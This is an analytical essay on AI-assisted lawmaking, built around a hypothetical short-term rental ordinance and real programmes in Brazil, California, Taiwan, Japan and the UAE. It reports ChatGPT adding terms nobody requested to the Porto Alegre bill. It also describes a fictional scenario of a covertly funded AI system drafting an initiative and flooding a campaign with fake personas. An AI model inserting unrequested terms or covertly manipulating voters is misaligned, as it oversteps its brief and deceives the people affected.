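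The designers have addressed some of these points. In the original study, Tessler and colleagues say that a group statement need not express a single view, and that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. In their 2026 assessment, they count "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" as common ground. They also treat the machine's statements as proposals for people to revise or reject, never as binding policy.

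This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the machine forces people to agree, but it describes what the machine could do more accurately than what its training encouraged. The researchers trained it to write statements that people would endorse, so an honest account of a disagreement would win only if people liked it more than a pleasant compromise. The reply also mostly fails to address the objection about private participation, and the 2026 assessment itself accepts that online mediation may do little to build trust and empathy.

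### Choosing between a map, a slate and a single statement

A map of opinion, a proportional slate and a consensus statement are useful at different points in law-making.

| Output | When it suits law-making | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Map of disagreement | The council doesn't yet know what divides people | The council needs a text to vote on |
| Proportional slate | The council needs a few distinct options or a fair report of public comments | The city needs a single rule |
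| Consensus statement | People want compatible things and need to settle the details | One side's rights are at stake, or the sides want opposite things |

The rental city could begin with a map, which might show that residents agree on night-time phone numbers but are split over the limit on nights. It could then use a slate to turn the split into a few complete proposals for a ranked vote. The city should not treat the slate as the decision, because the slate is meant to represent opinions and residents still have to choose between them. Once they have chosen, small mediated groups could work on exceptions, such as the one for spare rooms.

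The city should also allow the search for consensus to fail. It could call a statement a consensus only if at least 60% of each opinion group endorses it. If no statement qualifies, the council would receive the slate, with the number of residents who support each position. Otherwise, the organisers would have a reason to keep softening the text until everyone accepted it, and the council might end up with only a promise to "balance homes and tourism".

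## Turning an agreed position into legal text

Suppose the rental debate ends with 780 of the 1,000 residents endorsing the statement "Limit short lets to 90 nights a year." An inspector could not enforce that sentence without knowing whether it covers the retired couple's spare room, and a court would need to know what penalty it could impose.

Some of the support for an agreed statement may depend on what it leaves open. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that ambiguous drafting can help build consensus, because each side can assume that its own reading is the right one. They also discuss an exercise in which about 1,000 Americans used Polis to propose and vote on principles for AI behaviour, and they think many of these principles would be too vague to work as statutes.

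Professional drafters have the same problem with short laws. In the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel's *The Loophole* (2025), Manfred Kohler examines an EU rule that businesses may sell "only safe products". The rule doesn't specify how unlikely an accident must be, whether a product must be safe for children who play with it, or who makes the final decision. Courts can answer such questions, but Kohler warns that this usually takes decades.

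### From eight words to a clause

The table lists what a drafter has to settle before the city can enforce the limit.

| Point to settle | What the statement leaves open | Answer in the first draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Owners, tenants who sublet, or booking websites | The host, meaning whoever takes the payment |
| Duty | Whether to stop letting or stop advertising | Stop letting |
| Threshold | What counts as a short let, and 90 nights of what | Stays under 28 nights, counted per home and calendar year |
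| Exceptions | Spare rooms | Nights when the host sleeps there too |
| Enforcement | Who counts the nights | The host keeps a record |
| Sanction | What happens on night 91 | The host pays twice the price of the night |
| Start date | Bookings already made | 1 January, including existing bookings |
| Existing law | Leases that forbid subletting | Those leases still apply |

The resulting clause could read:

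> (1) A host must not let a home for short stays on more than 90 nights in a calendar year. A host is anyone who takes payment for a stay, and a short stay is a paid stay of fewer than 28 nights.
>
> (2) All short stays in a home count towards its limit, whoever the host is. Nights when the host also sleeps there do not count.
>
> (3) The host must record each night let, keep the record for two years and show it to a city inspector on request.
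>
> (4) For each night over the limit, the host must pay the city twice what the guests paid.
>
> (5) This section forms part of the Housing Ordinance from 1 January. It does not override a lease that forbids subletting.

Residents voted for the 90-night limit and almost nothing else in this text. Counting nights per home lets the owner of six flats sell 540 nights a year, while counting per owner would allow 90. The exception for spare rooms protects the retired couple, but it also gives other owners a reason to claim that they sleep in flats they never visit. If hosts keep the record, some will lie. Records kept by booking websites would be harder to falsify, but they would miss private bookings and give the city data on thousands of visitors. Under the draft, the host pays a fine on night 91 and the guests can stay, though another drafter might have cancelled the host's licence.

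Someone has to make these choices. A good drafter will list them for the council, but an AI drafter can write text that reads so smoothly that nobody notices them.

### What happened in Porto Alegre

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, asked ChatGPT to write a bill to stop the water department from charging property owners to replace stolen meters. A city council document shows ChatGPT's eight articles alongside the revision by the council's drafting staff.

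ChatGPT added terms Rosário had not requested. The department would have 30 days to replace a meter, and if it took longer, the owner would pay no water bills for the period without one. The department could still charge owners whose negligence had allowed the theft, which narrowed the protection Rosário had asked for. He told an interviewer that he kept the water bill exemption because it was a good idea, "even though it wasn't mine", according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024).

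The drafting staff kept all these terms but fitted the text into an existing law from 1987 and replaced "owner" with "user of the service", which would cover a tenant who pays the water bill. The council passed the bill unanimously without knowing that AI had written it. According to Fox News, Rosário said the bill would not have reached a vote if he had revealed this earlier.

The ordinance shows that a council can pass AI-written text, but it is weak evidence about the quality of AI drafting, because the subject was narrow, the model is now very old, and human drafters repaired the text. The unrequested terms are the more lasting problem, because a better model would probably write more plausible ones. The rental city could require its drafter, human or AI, to mark every term that goes beyond the agreed statement.

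The council could also use AI before anyone starts writing. In the same issue of *The Loophole*, Roy Lee tests how well several AI systems find the policy questions that drafting instructions fail to answer. That seems a better first use of a model, since the council can then answer the questions itself.

### Evidence on AI drafting

In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had six families of language models write constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents. In each of 40 sessions, one model played several characters who debated and voted. The sessions produced 627 clauses, which the researchers found legally relevant and often inventive.

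Many clauses lacked the details needed to apply them. Of the 86 about shutting down an agent, 27 required due process or something similar without naming anyone to provide it, and only 18 specified who could order a shutdown. Ricaud and Galushko call it "hollowing" when a text uses the language of a legal protection without the institution needed to provide it. They accept that their debate format may have left little room for such details, and constitutions are usually more general than ordinances. But a rental clause promising hosts "a fair hearing" would have the same fault if it didn't specify who holds the hearing.

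The choice of model also affected the content. In one model family, 50% of the clauses were about freedom of thought and expression, compared with 12% in another. The character that always spoke first supplied 36% of the clauses that the researchers could trace to a character, compared with about 15% for most of the others. It spoke first only because its file name came first alphabetically. Ricaud and Galushko conclude that such systems can assist human lawmakers but can't replace them.

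Lawyers in the US House office that drafts legislation reportedly spend longer fixing bills that staffers and outside groups wrote with chatbots than they would spend writing them from scratch. This finding comes from a Politico investigation based on interviews with eight current and former officials, summarised in The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* lists wrong terms and incorrect citations among the faults. Gizmodo reports that requests to the office rose 72% in two years, but that figure covers all requests, so it doesn't show how many involved AI.

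These complaints are about amateurs using general chatbots, and a drafting office that gave a current model the existing code and its own manual might do much better. There is little direct evidence either way, because most tests cover easier tasks, such as explaining a finished law rather than deciding what it should say. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) tested six models on writing the official reasons for 15 Romanian legislative changes. The best three scored about 4.6 out of 5 for closeness to the real documents, as judged by AI models. Apolitical reports that New Zealand's drafting office tried AI only on explanatory notes for amendment bills.

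### The United Arab Emirates' programme

The most ambitious government programme is in the United Arab Emirates. Its Cabinet has set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office, and in January 2026 the government published a white paper written with the consultancy PwC and the AI company Presight, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE unveils regulatory intelligence ecosystem whitepaper*. The government plans to put all the country's legislation, regulation and case law into one machine-readable system that would find gaps and conflicts, draft new laws for people to review, and track the effects of laws in force. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* notes that the white paper ranks coherence and clarity above speed.

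The government was still developing the system in November 2026. Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reports that, according to the minister Maryam Al Hammadi, the system was meant to make the legislative cycle up to 70% faster, and the government hoped to open it to public bodies, legislators and legal specialists in 2027. Its inputs include public opinion, court rulings and data on government services. A federal decree-law reported in December 2026 bars AI from taking over the decision-making powers of government authorities and requires human review of AI recommendations, according to The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026).

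So the programme can't yet show whether AI drafts are good, and its main published target is about speed. Faster drafting would not help the rental city if the text allowed 540 nights.

### Testing a draft on cases

The city can check whether a draft does what residents want by applying it to hypothetical cases. These should include ordinary cases, borderline ones and attempts to get round the rule. Residents' assistants can ask them about their concerns, and a model can play a landlord looking for loopholes.

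A random sample of residents then says how each case should come out, without seeing the draft. A lawyer who hasn't seen their answers applies the draft to the same cases and notes which words determine each result. The table gives invented results for a sample of 100.

| Case | Residents who would allow it | Result under the draft | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retired couple let their spare room for 200 nights | 88 | Allowed | Keep |
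| The owner of six flats lets each for 90 nights | 24 | Allowed | Revise |
| A host lets a flat for the last 90 nights of one year and the first 90 of the next | 17 | Allowed | Revise |
| A storm strands guests for a 91st night | 94 | Fined | Revise |
| A couple working abroad let their only home for 120 nights | 52 | Fined | Council decides |

Replacing "a calendar year" with "any 12 months" easily fixes the third case. The second is harder to fix because residents have rejected 540 nights but haven't said whether the owner should get 90 nights in total or be able to let only one of the flats. The drafter should write both versions and ask residents again.

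After each revision, the lawyer has to rerun every case, because fixing the result in one can make another come out wrong. An exception for stranded guests, for example, might also excuse a host who cites bad weather every weekend. The city should withhold some cases until the end, so that the lawyer can't just patch the text to fit the ones she has seen.

Residents' answers can also reflect prejudice. If they would let a retired couple rent out a room but not two students in the same position, the drafter shouldn't write that distinction into law. The drafter can easily check for this by changing the people in a case and keeping the other facts the same.

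When a case divides residents, the elected council should decide it in a public vote. A sample of 100 is too small to show which side has the majority in a split as close as 52 to 48. A larger survey might, but somebody would still have to defend the choice to the losing side, and neither a drafter nor an AI model is accountable to them. The council could set a threshold in advance, such as deciding any case on which fewer than two-thirds of the sample agree. It should also decide any case that affects someone's basic rights, however many residents agree, and people could still challenge its decision in court.

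### Whether readers agree on the meaning

Hosts will ask their assistants what the ordinance allows, and some judges have already consulted chatbots about the meaning of legal words. Older models were unreliable at this. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes, asking about each in nine ways, such as "is John covered?" and "is John not covered?" Only 9 of the 2,070 model-dispute pairs produced the same judgement across all nine wordings. Some of the wordings were confusing even for people, but the models were often inconsistent on the simpler ones too.

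*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) found that leading models sometimes picked a different winner when asked the same question about a real case again. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, and the first used ones chosen for having little training beyond the basic stages. Current models are probably more consistent.

A model's answer can mislead even if it is the same every time. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that asking a model for a word's ordinary meaning assumes there is one correct answer. If half the city thinks a houseboat is a "home" and half doesn't, a model that always answers yes hides a dispute that the council should settle.

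Disagreement is more useful when it shows a drafter which words to fix. He and colleagues gave five models 56 rules adapted from the principles that guide Anthropic's Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the scenarios. Those rules were much vaguer than an ordinance, with phrases such as "solely for humanity's benefit". The researchers then had one model read each rule in 12 ways, some literal and some based on the rule's purpose, while software rewrote the rule to reduce disagreement, which they measured as

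*D* = −Σ *P* log₂ *P*

Here *P* is the share of readings that reach a given verdict, and the sum runs over the possible verdicts. *D* is 1 if the 12 readings split six to six on the houseboat, 0.41 if they split eleven to one, and 0 if they all agree. The method rewrites the rule to lower *D* in the worst case, and can penalise rewrites that make the rule too long. The rewriting made judgements significantly more consistent.

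But a clause can be wrong even if all its readers agree on what it means. All 12 readings of the first rental draft could agree that the owner of six flats may let them for 540 nights. The draft would then get a perfect score for agreement, even though three-quarters of the sample rejected that result. The city therefore needs the residents' verdicts as well as this measure, which only detects unclear wording.

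### Fixed rules and broad standards

Instead of a 90-night limit, the council could adopt a standard, such as "hosts must not let homes so often that they unreasonably disturb neighbours or reduce the supply of housing." The limit would stop a quiet host from letting on night 91 but do nothing about a noisy one on night 20. The standard could address both cases, but nobody would know in advance how many nights it allows.

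Kohler welcomes "every additional meaningful sentence" that clarifies a law. Caputo gives reasons to doubt that added detail can ever be enough. Lawmakers can't foresee every situation, and they often don't know what they would want in the ones they miss. Judges therefore extend a law to new cases by looking at earlier decisions, and where those support several answers, they choose by considering principles such as justice. A rule's meaning becomes clearer as courts apply it this way. Caputo also acknowledges that the people who interpret a law may use that power against the public's wishes.

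That danger is a good reason to start with a number when turning preferences into law. Residents can choose 90 nights and check whether they got it, whereas a standard leaves most of the decision to inspectors and judges. Cases nobody imagined will still come up. For example, a website might let members exchange stays for points, and a judge would have to decide whether points are "payment".

The city can help that judge by publishing the test cases with the ordinance, including the residents' verdicts and, where residents were divided, the council's reasons. The judge would then have a small set of precedents even for the first dispute. A standard makes more sense for situations that are rare and vary widely, such as emergencies that keep guests past their last night.

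### Rules tailored to each person

If assistants know so much about people, the city could in theory set a separate limit for each host. Software might predict how much trouble each would cause and allow a careful host 150 nights and a careless one 20. This would avoid punishing quiet hosts for other people's parties.

The errors would be hard to justify. Suppose 20 of the city's 200 hosts would cause serious trouble, and the software classifies about 85% of each group correctly. It would restrict 17 of the hosts who would cause trouble and 27 of those who wouldn't, so most of the people it restricted would have done nothing wrong. If it were less accurate for poorer or less educated people, as digital twins have been, hosts from those groups would be wrongly restricted more often.

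Tailoring would also make the law less predictable. Viktor couldn't tell whether the 60th night upstairs was legal without seeing his neighbour's private score, and an owner couldn't plan a year of bookings if the limit moved with each new prediction. When one limit covers everyone, a majority that sets it harshly has to live under it too. Personal limits would weaken that political safeguard, because the majority could restrict others without restricting itself.

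Tailoring a law to each person's preferences makes even less sense here, since the owner of six flats would choose no limit. It could work for choices that affect only the person making them, such as how the city sends licence reminders.

Laws already treat people differently based on facts that anyone can check, as income tax does. The rental clause does this by exempting nights when the host sleeps at home. A few public categories like this capture much of the benefit of tailoring the law to each person, and a host can prove it if the city has put her in the wrong one. The rule stays the same for everyone, but her assistant can tailor the explanation by telling her how many nights she has left.

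## Getting the text enacted

Residents have tested the rental ordinance, but it has no legal force until someone with authority adopts it. A draft can be adopted by several routes, which differ in who makes the final decision.

| Route | Who has the final say | What residents can do if they dislike the result |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to the council | The councillors | Vote against them at the next election |
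| A party that promises to use public input | The party's councillors, if they have enough votes | Withdraw their support from the party |
| A binding ballot measure | The voters | Collect signatures for another measure |

AI can do much of the work on any of these routes without changing who decides. Most existing programmes are advisory, so a large number of contributions does not show that participants influenced the law.

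### Brazil's Senate

Since 2012, any Brazilian has been able to suggest a law to the Senate through a website called e-Cidadania or a free phone line. Noveck, Dias De Queiroz and colleagues (2025) describe the process in *From Citizen to Senator*. A suggestion can be up to 140 characters long. A team of 15 checks more than a thousand a month against constitutional requirements, and the public then has four months to support the ones that pass. A suggestion with 20,000 supporters goes to a committee, which can turn it into a bill.

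By 2025, people had submitted over 120,000 ideas, which had influenced 46 bills, or about one bill for every 2,600 ideas. None of the ideas had become law as submitted. The ratio understates the programme's influence because many submissions repeat one another. But "influenced" is a vague term, and a bill may never become law.

More recent figures suggest that most ideas drop out before reaching the 20,000-supporter threshold. Between January and September 2026, 19 ideas reached it and five became bills, according to Senado Notícias' *Ideias enviadas via e-Cidadania viraram projetos de lei em 2026* (2026). If people were still submitting about a thousand ideas a month, roughly one in 500 reached the threshold, and about a quarter of those became bills.

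A proposal doesn't always need popular support to become a bill. One man proposed putting hanging vegetable gardens in centres that educate people with disabilities. The idea got few votes, but a senator liked it and introduced it as a bill. An idea can also fail despite wide support. If 30,000 people want the same thing but split equally between three similar proposals, each gets 10,000 and none qualifies. Noveck and colleagues suggest that AI could spot such duplicates and invite people to join an existing proposal.

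The Senate already uses AI for narrower jobs, such as writing plain-language summaries of bills and helping staff choose questions from the public for committee hearings. In 2024, people sent 69,000 questions to 440 hearings, and senators reportedly read or answered 90% of them. That would average about 140 per hearing, so many could have received only brief attention.

Another AI tool searches the e-Cidadania archive for relevant ideas when a senator asks the Senate's legislative consultants to help prepare a bill, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Cidadãos ajudam a escrever projetos de lei com ferramenta de inteligência artificial*. Consultants may therefore find an idea even if its author couldn't organise 20,000 supporters. The consultant still chooses what to use, and the senator decides whether to introduce the bill. If consultants recorded which ideas they used, the public could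 see whether the search made any difference.

Brazilians can also vote yes or no on every bill before the Senate. They have cast about 34 million votes, which senators are free to ignore. The voters are self-selected, and interest groups can mobilise their supporters, so the totals may not reflect public opinion. In an essay for the same collection, the philosopher José Luis Martí asks what political effect these votes have had. Another contributor, Cristiano Ferri, who used to run an innovation lab in Brazil's lower house, warns that members of Congress may not use even a much better map of public opinion.

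### Engaged California

California has been building a programme of online public discussion called Engaged California. It began in 2025 with residents affected by the Los Angeles fires, whose input led to 19 recommendations for the recovery. In a second pilot, more than 1,450 state employees offered over 2,500 ideas for improving government, according to the governor's office (*Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*).

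The first statewide exercise was about how AI was affecting people's work and the economy. The questionnaire was open from 7 May to 2 July 2026, and small group discussions followed (Engaged California, *Impact of AI on work*, 2026). The plan was to select discussion participants who reflected the state's workforce.

The governor released a report on residents' priorities in October. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), the themes with the most support were holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. None of them is specifically about jobs, the original subject. Participants may have cared more about other things, and a good process should let them say so. But anyone relying on the report would want to check how the organisers got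 from individual answers to those three themes.

The governor said the recommendations would help guide policy and add to a framework that includes SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, before the questionnaire opened, so the exercise can't have influenced it. It is too early to expect a new law based on an October report. The 19 recommendations from the fire pilot are a fairer test because the state has had longer to act on them.

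The statewide exercise was about AI, and the governor's office did not describe AI as a tool for running it. State officials chose the topic, organised the discussions and kept the power to decide what to do with the results.

### What AB 2103 changed

Governor Newsom's administration had created Engaged California without a law establishing it, so a later governor could easily have dropped it. Assembly member Jacqui Irwin introduced AB 2103 to keep the programme going from one administration to the next, according to the California State Assembly's *AB 2103* (2026). The Assembly gave the bill final approval by 79 to 0, and Newsom signed it on 19 September 2026. The law establishes the programme from 1 January 2027, days before he leaves office.

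The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2103* (2026) makes the programme permanent but does not guarantee that it will hold any discussions. It can hold one only after the Speaker of the Assembly, the leader of the Senate or the Secretary of Government Operations chooses a topic. It also needs money from the legislature or another state body, unless there is a state of emergency. Residents and outside organisations can't choose topics. Outside organisations may help pay for the programme, but they can't take part in the discussions.

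A topic must be one the state could reasonably act on. This is sensible, because it would rule out asking residents about something the state has no power to change. But no agency has to adopt a recommendation or explain why it rejected one.

The reporting requirement may be the most useful part of the law. Every February, the office that runs the programme must tell the legislature's budget committee what participants recommended and whether each recommendation needs a new law or more money. It must also report whether the state carried out earlier years' recommendations and whether they helped. The first report under these rules should be due in February 2027, and it could finally show what happened to the 19 fire recommendations.

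### vTaiwan

California modelled its programme on Taiwan's experience. In vTaiwan, which civic technology volunteers started with government support in 2014, participants discuss a policy online before officials and affected groups meet. In its best-known case, in 2015, participants used Polis to find statements that both supporters and opponents of the ride-hailing company Uber accepted. These statements set the agenda for a public meeting with officials, Uber and taxi drivers. The government issued new taxi rules the following year.

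In that case, officials agreed to attend, negotiated with the companies and drafted the rules, and the software wrote nothing. The case is good evidence that public input can shape regulation when a ministry already needs an answer and takes part from the beginning. It is weaker evidence for subjects that officials would prefer to avoid, because vTaiwan can't make the government act.

Supporters often cite a 2018 count in which vTaiwan had dealt with 26 issues, more than 80% of which had led to government action. "Action" covers much more than passing a law, and the government might have taken some of it anyway.

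If a petition on Join, Taiwan's official petition site, gets 5,000 supporters within 60 days, the responsible ministry has to give a substantive reply, normally within two months. The ministry can still reject the proposal.

### Fifty cases of AI in public participation

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, examined 50 uses of AI in public participation across 22 countries. The OECD reports in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* that most governments use AI in pilots or one-off projects, with local governments leading. The most common tools analyse contributions, answer participants' questions or translate.

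AI tools can save a lot of work. The OECD paper *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* describes a consultation on design rules for new building in Cambridge, England. The city asked residents for suggestions, drafted five principles and asked for comments. AI helped analyse the responses, and staff estimated that it halved the time needed for the analysis. But the city itself wrote the principles and decided how to respond to the comments.

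The British government is testing a similar tool called Consult. A consultation with 30,000 responses normally takes 25 analysts three months. In a trial on Scottish rules for cosmetic procedures, the tool identified themes well and sped up the analysts' review, but it had difficulty detecting missing themes. In the rental city, a missing theme could be the one that only Viktor raised.

The study found that public participation's effect on policy is often small or hard to assess. It concluded that AI can't close the gap between participation and decisions, which often comes from a lack of political will or from consultations that governments hold only because the law requires them. An agency can use AI to read comments faster and still ignore them.

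In the OECD's 2023 survey, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt the opinions expressed in a public consultation, a smaller proportion than in 2021. The 50 cases came from desk research and are not a representative sample, so they can't show how often AI-assisted participation changes a law, and the OECD cautions against generalising from them.

In *What can governments do?*, the OECD recommends that governments disclose their use of AI, give people a way to complain and offer low-tech ways to take part. It also warns against using AI to predict what citizens think instead of asking them. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) likewise treats AI as a way to support participation rather than replace it.

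### Japan's Team Mirai

A party can run for office on a promise to act on public input. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer, founded Team Mirai in Japan in 2025, and the party won 11 of the 465 seats in the lower house in 2026.

Team Mirai publishes its manifesto on a website designed for software projects, where anyone can see each change. People can discuss a policy with a chatbot, which turns their suggestions into proposed edits. Party staff decide which edits to accept. The party also uses AI to write plain-language explanations of bills before the Diet, Japan's parliament.

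The AI helps people write usable suggestions, while the party keeps control of its programme. Contributors are probably more interested in technology than most voters. That would be a serious flaw in a public consultation, but it matters less for a party, which is entitled to listen to its supporters and must still win votes from everyone else.

The public record of edits can show how someone's suggestion reached the manifesto, but its influence after that is much harder to follow. A group needs 20 members to introduce an ordinary bill in the lower house, and 50 if the bill affects the budget. Team Mirai therefore needs at least nine allies to introduce any bill, and the final text will depend on what those allies want. There seems to be no well-documented case yet of a bill or amendment that began as a suggestion to the party's chatbot.

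In the rental city, a similar party with one councillor could propose the residents' ordinance but would need three more votes to pass it. If two other councillors were already in favour, the party could trade its vote on the budget for the third. The ordinance would then pass because of both public input and an ordinary political deal.

### Ballot measures

Where the law allows binding ballot measures, residents can pass a law without the council. The sponsors write the text and collect the required number of signatures, and then voters decide on it. If it passes, it becomes law unless a court strikes it down.

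In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026) argues that AI will make citizens' initiatives cheaper and more frequent by drafting them, organising signature drives and tailoring arguments to individual voters. Altman, a political scientist who specialises in direct democracy, thinks these initiatives can act as a safety valve when people are dissatisfied with their government. But they could make a country less stable if AI replaces the discussion and organising that normally come before a vote and fills the campaign with synthetic content.

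Altman imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI system with hidden funding identifies public anxiety about immigration, drafts an initiative for mass deportation and collects the signatures within days. Thousands of invented people then argue for it online. The initiative passes with 58% of the vote and causes a constitutional crisis, even though citizens started it and voted for it.

The scenario is fictional, and the real events Altman cites are weak evidence about citizens' initiatives. One is a fake recording that circulated before Slovakia's 2023 election. Another is Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, which Parliament called years before modern language models existed.

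The worry about signatures has better evidence behind it. In the petition experiment by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, persuasive chats raised signing rates by about 20 percentage points. Suppose the rental city requires 100 signatures for a ballot measure, and 50 residents would sign a proposal if someone simply asked them. With an effect that large, chatbots could raise the total to about 250, mostly from people who already sympathised.

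Petition signatures are useful partly because they are hard to collect. A sponsor who gets enough of them has usually found volunteers, answered objections and shown that some people care. If software does this work, the same number of signatures is much weaker evidence of public support. A city could require more signatures, but groups without good software would then struggle to collect enough.

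There is also a case for making initiatives cheaper. The owner of six flats can afford a lawyer to write a measure and a company to collect signatures, but Ines can't. An assistant that drafted a competent text and found 20 neighbours willing to help would reduce the owner's advantage. Opponents could also use AI, but this would help them only if they had enough time and money to respond.

Altman prefers "Augmented Deliberation" to keeping AI out of direct democracy. The proposed safeguards include watermarks on AI content, AI platforms run in the public interest, and independent audits of algorithms. These might help voters judge a campaign, but they wouldn't restore the information that signatures used to provide.

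Slowing the process after the signatures are submitted seems more promising. In Oregon, panels of about two dozen voters have questioned both sides of a ballot measure and written a page for the official voters' guide. In Switzerland, parliament can put a counter-proposal on the same ballot, and citizens can say which they prefer if both pass. That would let Ines support licences without accepting the number of nights the sponsors had chosen. Neither procedure would stop a majority from taking away tenants' rights, so constitutional limits and courts would still be necessary.

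### Binding votes cast by an AI proxy

An AI delegate that cast Ines's ballot would go well beyond current practice. The OECD found very little use of AI agents in public participation, though it expects that citizens might eventually own agents that voice their opinions for them.

Election law is a major obstacle to having AI vote for people. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, requires secret ballots. Germany's Federal Elections Act forbids anyone to vote on another person's behalf. Britain allows proxies, but a proxy must be a person who is eligible to vote and can act for no more than four others, which stops one person from collecting many votes. A company whose software voted for 700 residents would defeat the purpose of that limit, even if each resident had a separate AI delegate.

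These rules don't stop Ines from asking her assistant how to vote and copying its answer onto her ballot. The vote would legally be hers, though she would have given it no more thought than if a delegate had cast it. But she would still have to look at the ballot, and she could change her mind in the voting booth without anyone knowing.

If Ines's delegate had readable instructions, she would lose that privacy, and others could bribe her or her landlord could pressure her. Encryption could hide her vote from the city clerk, but it wouldn't help if a vote buyer could make her open the delegate's settings on her phone.

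Legislatures have experimented with a much narrower kind of proxy. During the pandemic, the US House of Representatives let an absent member vote through a colleague, who had to follow the member's exact instructions and had no authority to interpret what the member would have wanted. An AI that transmitted a choice Ines had already made would raise fewer problems than one that worked out the choice for her, but it would still have to follow the rules on secrecy and identity.

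Advisory polls usually have fewer legal restrictions. The rental city could let delegates vote in one, count their votes separately, and leave the binding decision to the council.

### Shareholder meetings as a test

Companies are a safer place to test AI proxies because their shareholders routinely let others vote on their behalf. Shareholders also face too many decisions for most people to consider. Someone with savings in 400 companies that each hold ten votes a year would have 4,000 votes to cast, which would take 67 hours at a minute each.

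Even in shareholder voting, software itself might not be able to hold the legal authority to vote. Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, lets a shareholder authorise "another person or persons" to act as proxy. A firm or an individual would therefore probably have to hold the authority and use the AI to decide how to vote.

Standing voting instructions already exist. In 2025, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission raised no objection when the oil company ExxonMobil offered individual shareholders a way to vote automatically with its board. Shareholders can opt out or override the instruction, but the company offered no equivalent option to vote against the board. Whoever designs a default like this may benefit from it. A good AI proxy would let people set their own priorities, such as opposing large bonuses after a bad year.

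A trial could give 1,000 investors an assistant that predicts their votes on 30 resolutions. Each investor would first vote on a random ten of them without seeing the predictions, and the researchers would compare those votes with what the assistant predicted. They could also record how often investors corrected the assistant, and whether its predictions were less accurate for those with small holdings. The assistant should only make predictions at first, and later cast votes on minor resolutions if its predictions were accurate enough.

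A successful trial in shareholder votes would still be limited evidence that the approach works in public votes. Shareholders mostly share an interest in the company's value, have votes in proportion to their shares and can sell if they dislike the outcome. Ines has one vote and can't easily leave the city when an ordinance goes against her. Secrecy also matters less in most shareholder votes, so the trial would provide little evidence about how to protect her from her landlord.

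### What makes public input count

An advisory process needs rules for what happens after people have given their advice. The rental city could adopt this one before the consultation begins:

> The council must hold a public vote on the residents' draft within 60 days of receiving it. A councillor who proposes to change or reject a clause must publish a reason. The clerk must publish the draft, the reasons and each councillor's vote in one place.

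The council could still reject everything, but residents would know which councillors had done so and why. Without a deadline, councillors could avoid an unpopular vote by leaving the draft in committee, and if they weren't named, each could blame the others for the rejection.

AB 2103 requires a public body to follow up on recommendations, but it doesn't require the responsible agency to respond or set a deadline for a response. Taiwan's Join platform requires the agency to reply by a deadline, but nothing more. In Brazil, an idea that meets the threshold goes to a committee, which doesn't have to turn it into a bill. A ballot measure needs no such duty because a successful vote changes the law directly.

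These rules could produce empty replies. A councillor might write "not in the public interest" beside every clause, or an AI could word the same refusal politely in 30 different ways. The city could require each reason to address the residents' main argument and let residents challenge any reason that doesn't. There is little direct evidence on whether such rules lead governments to adopt more public proposals, so their clearest benefit is making refusals visible.

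None of these programmes has a complete public record tracing one person's statement through an AI system to a clause in force. Taiwan's Uber rules come close, but the software involved did not use a language model. In Brazil and California, the record is strongest at the start, when officials count ideas and participants, and weakest near the point where the text becomes law.

The rental city could improve on this by publishing the council's own draft before it asks residents for theirs. If the council had planned to allow 120 nights and adopted 90 after the consultation, that would be some evidence that residents had influenced the rule, though not proof, because the hotel owner might have lobbied for 90 during the same weeks. The published reasons and a register of the councillors' meetings would help residents judge which explanation was more likely.

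## Keeping out fake participants and manipulation

The more a council has to act on what residents submit, the more someone with money at stake can gain by faking submissions. For example, an owner of six flats who wants to stop the 90-night limit could interfere at five points.

| Where it enters | What the owner does | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| List of participants | Invents 200 residents | The clerk, by checking the voter roll |
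| Names | Signs a comment as Viktor | Viktor, if he ever sees it |
| Accounts | Runs 50 assistants that pose as separate residents | Whoever issues the accounts |
| Text of an opinion | Writes something that misleads the AI mediator | The rest of his group, when they read its statement |
| Assistants themselves | Pays their provider to favour "no limit" | An auditor who compares providers |

The last two would get past any identity check, because everyone taking part is a real resident with one account.

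### Fake comments on record

People were faking public comments in bulk before they had language models to help. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received 22 million comments as it prepared to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that 18 million were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). A broadband industry group had paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them, or about 50 cents each. Its contractors were supposed to recruit supporters with gift cards, but instead made up responses under real people's names. A 19-year-old student who supported net neutrality used automated software to submit 7.7 million comments under fake names. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies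 knew directly of the fraud, so a sponsor can apparently buy fake support without realising it.

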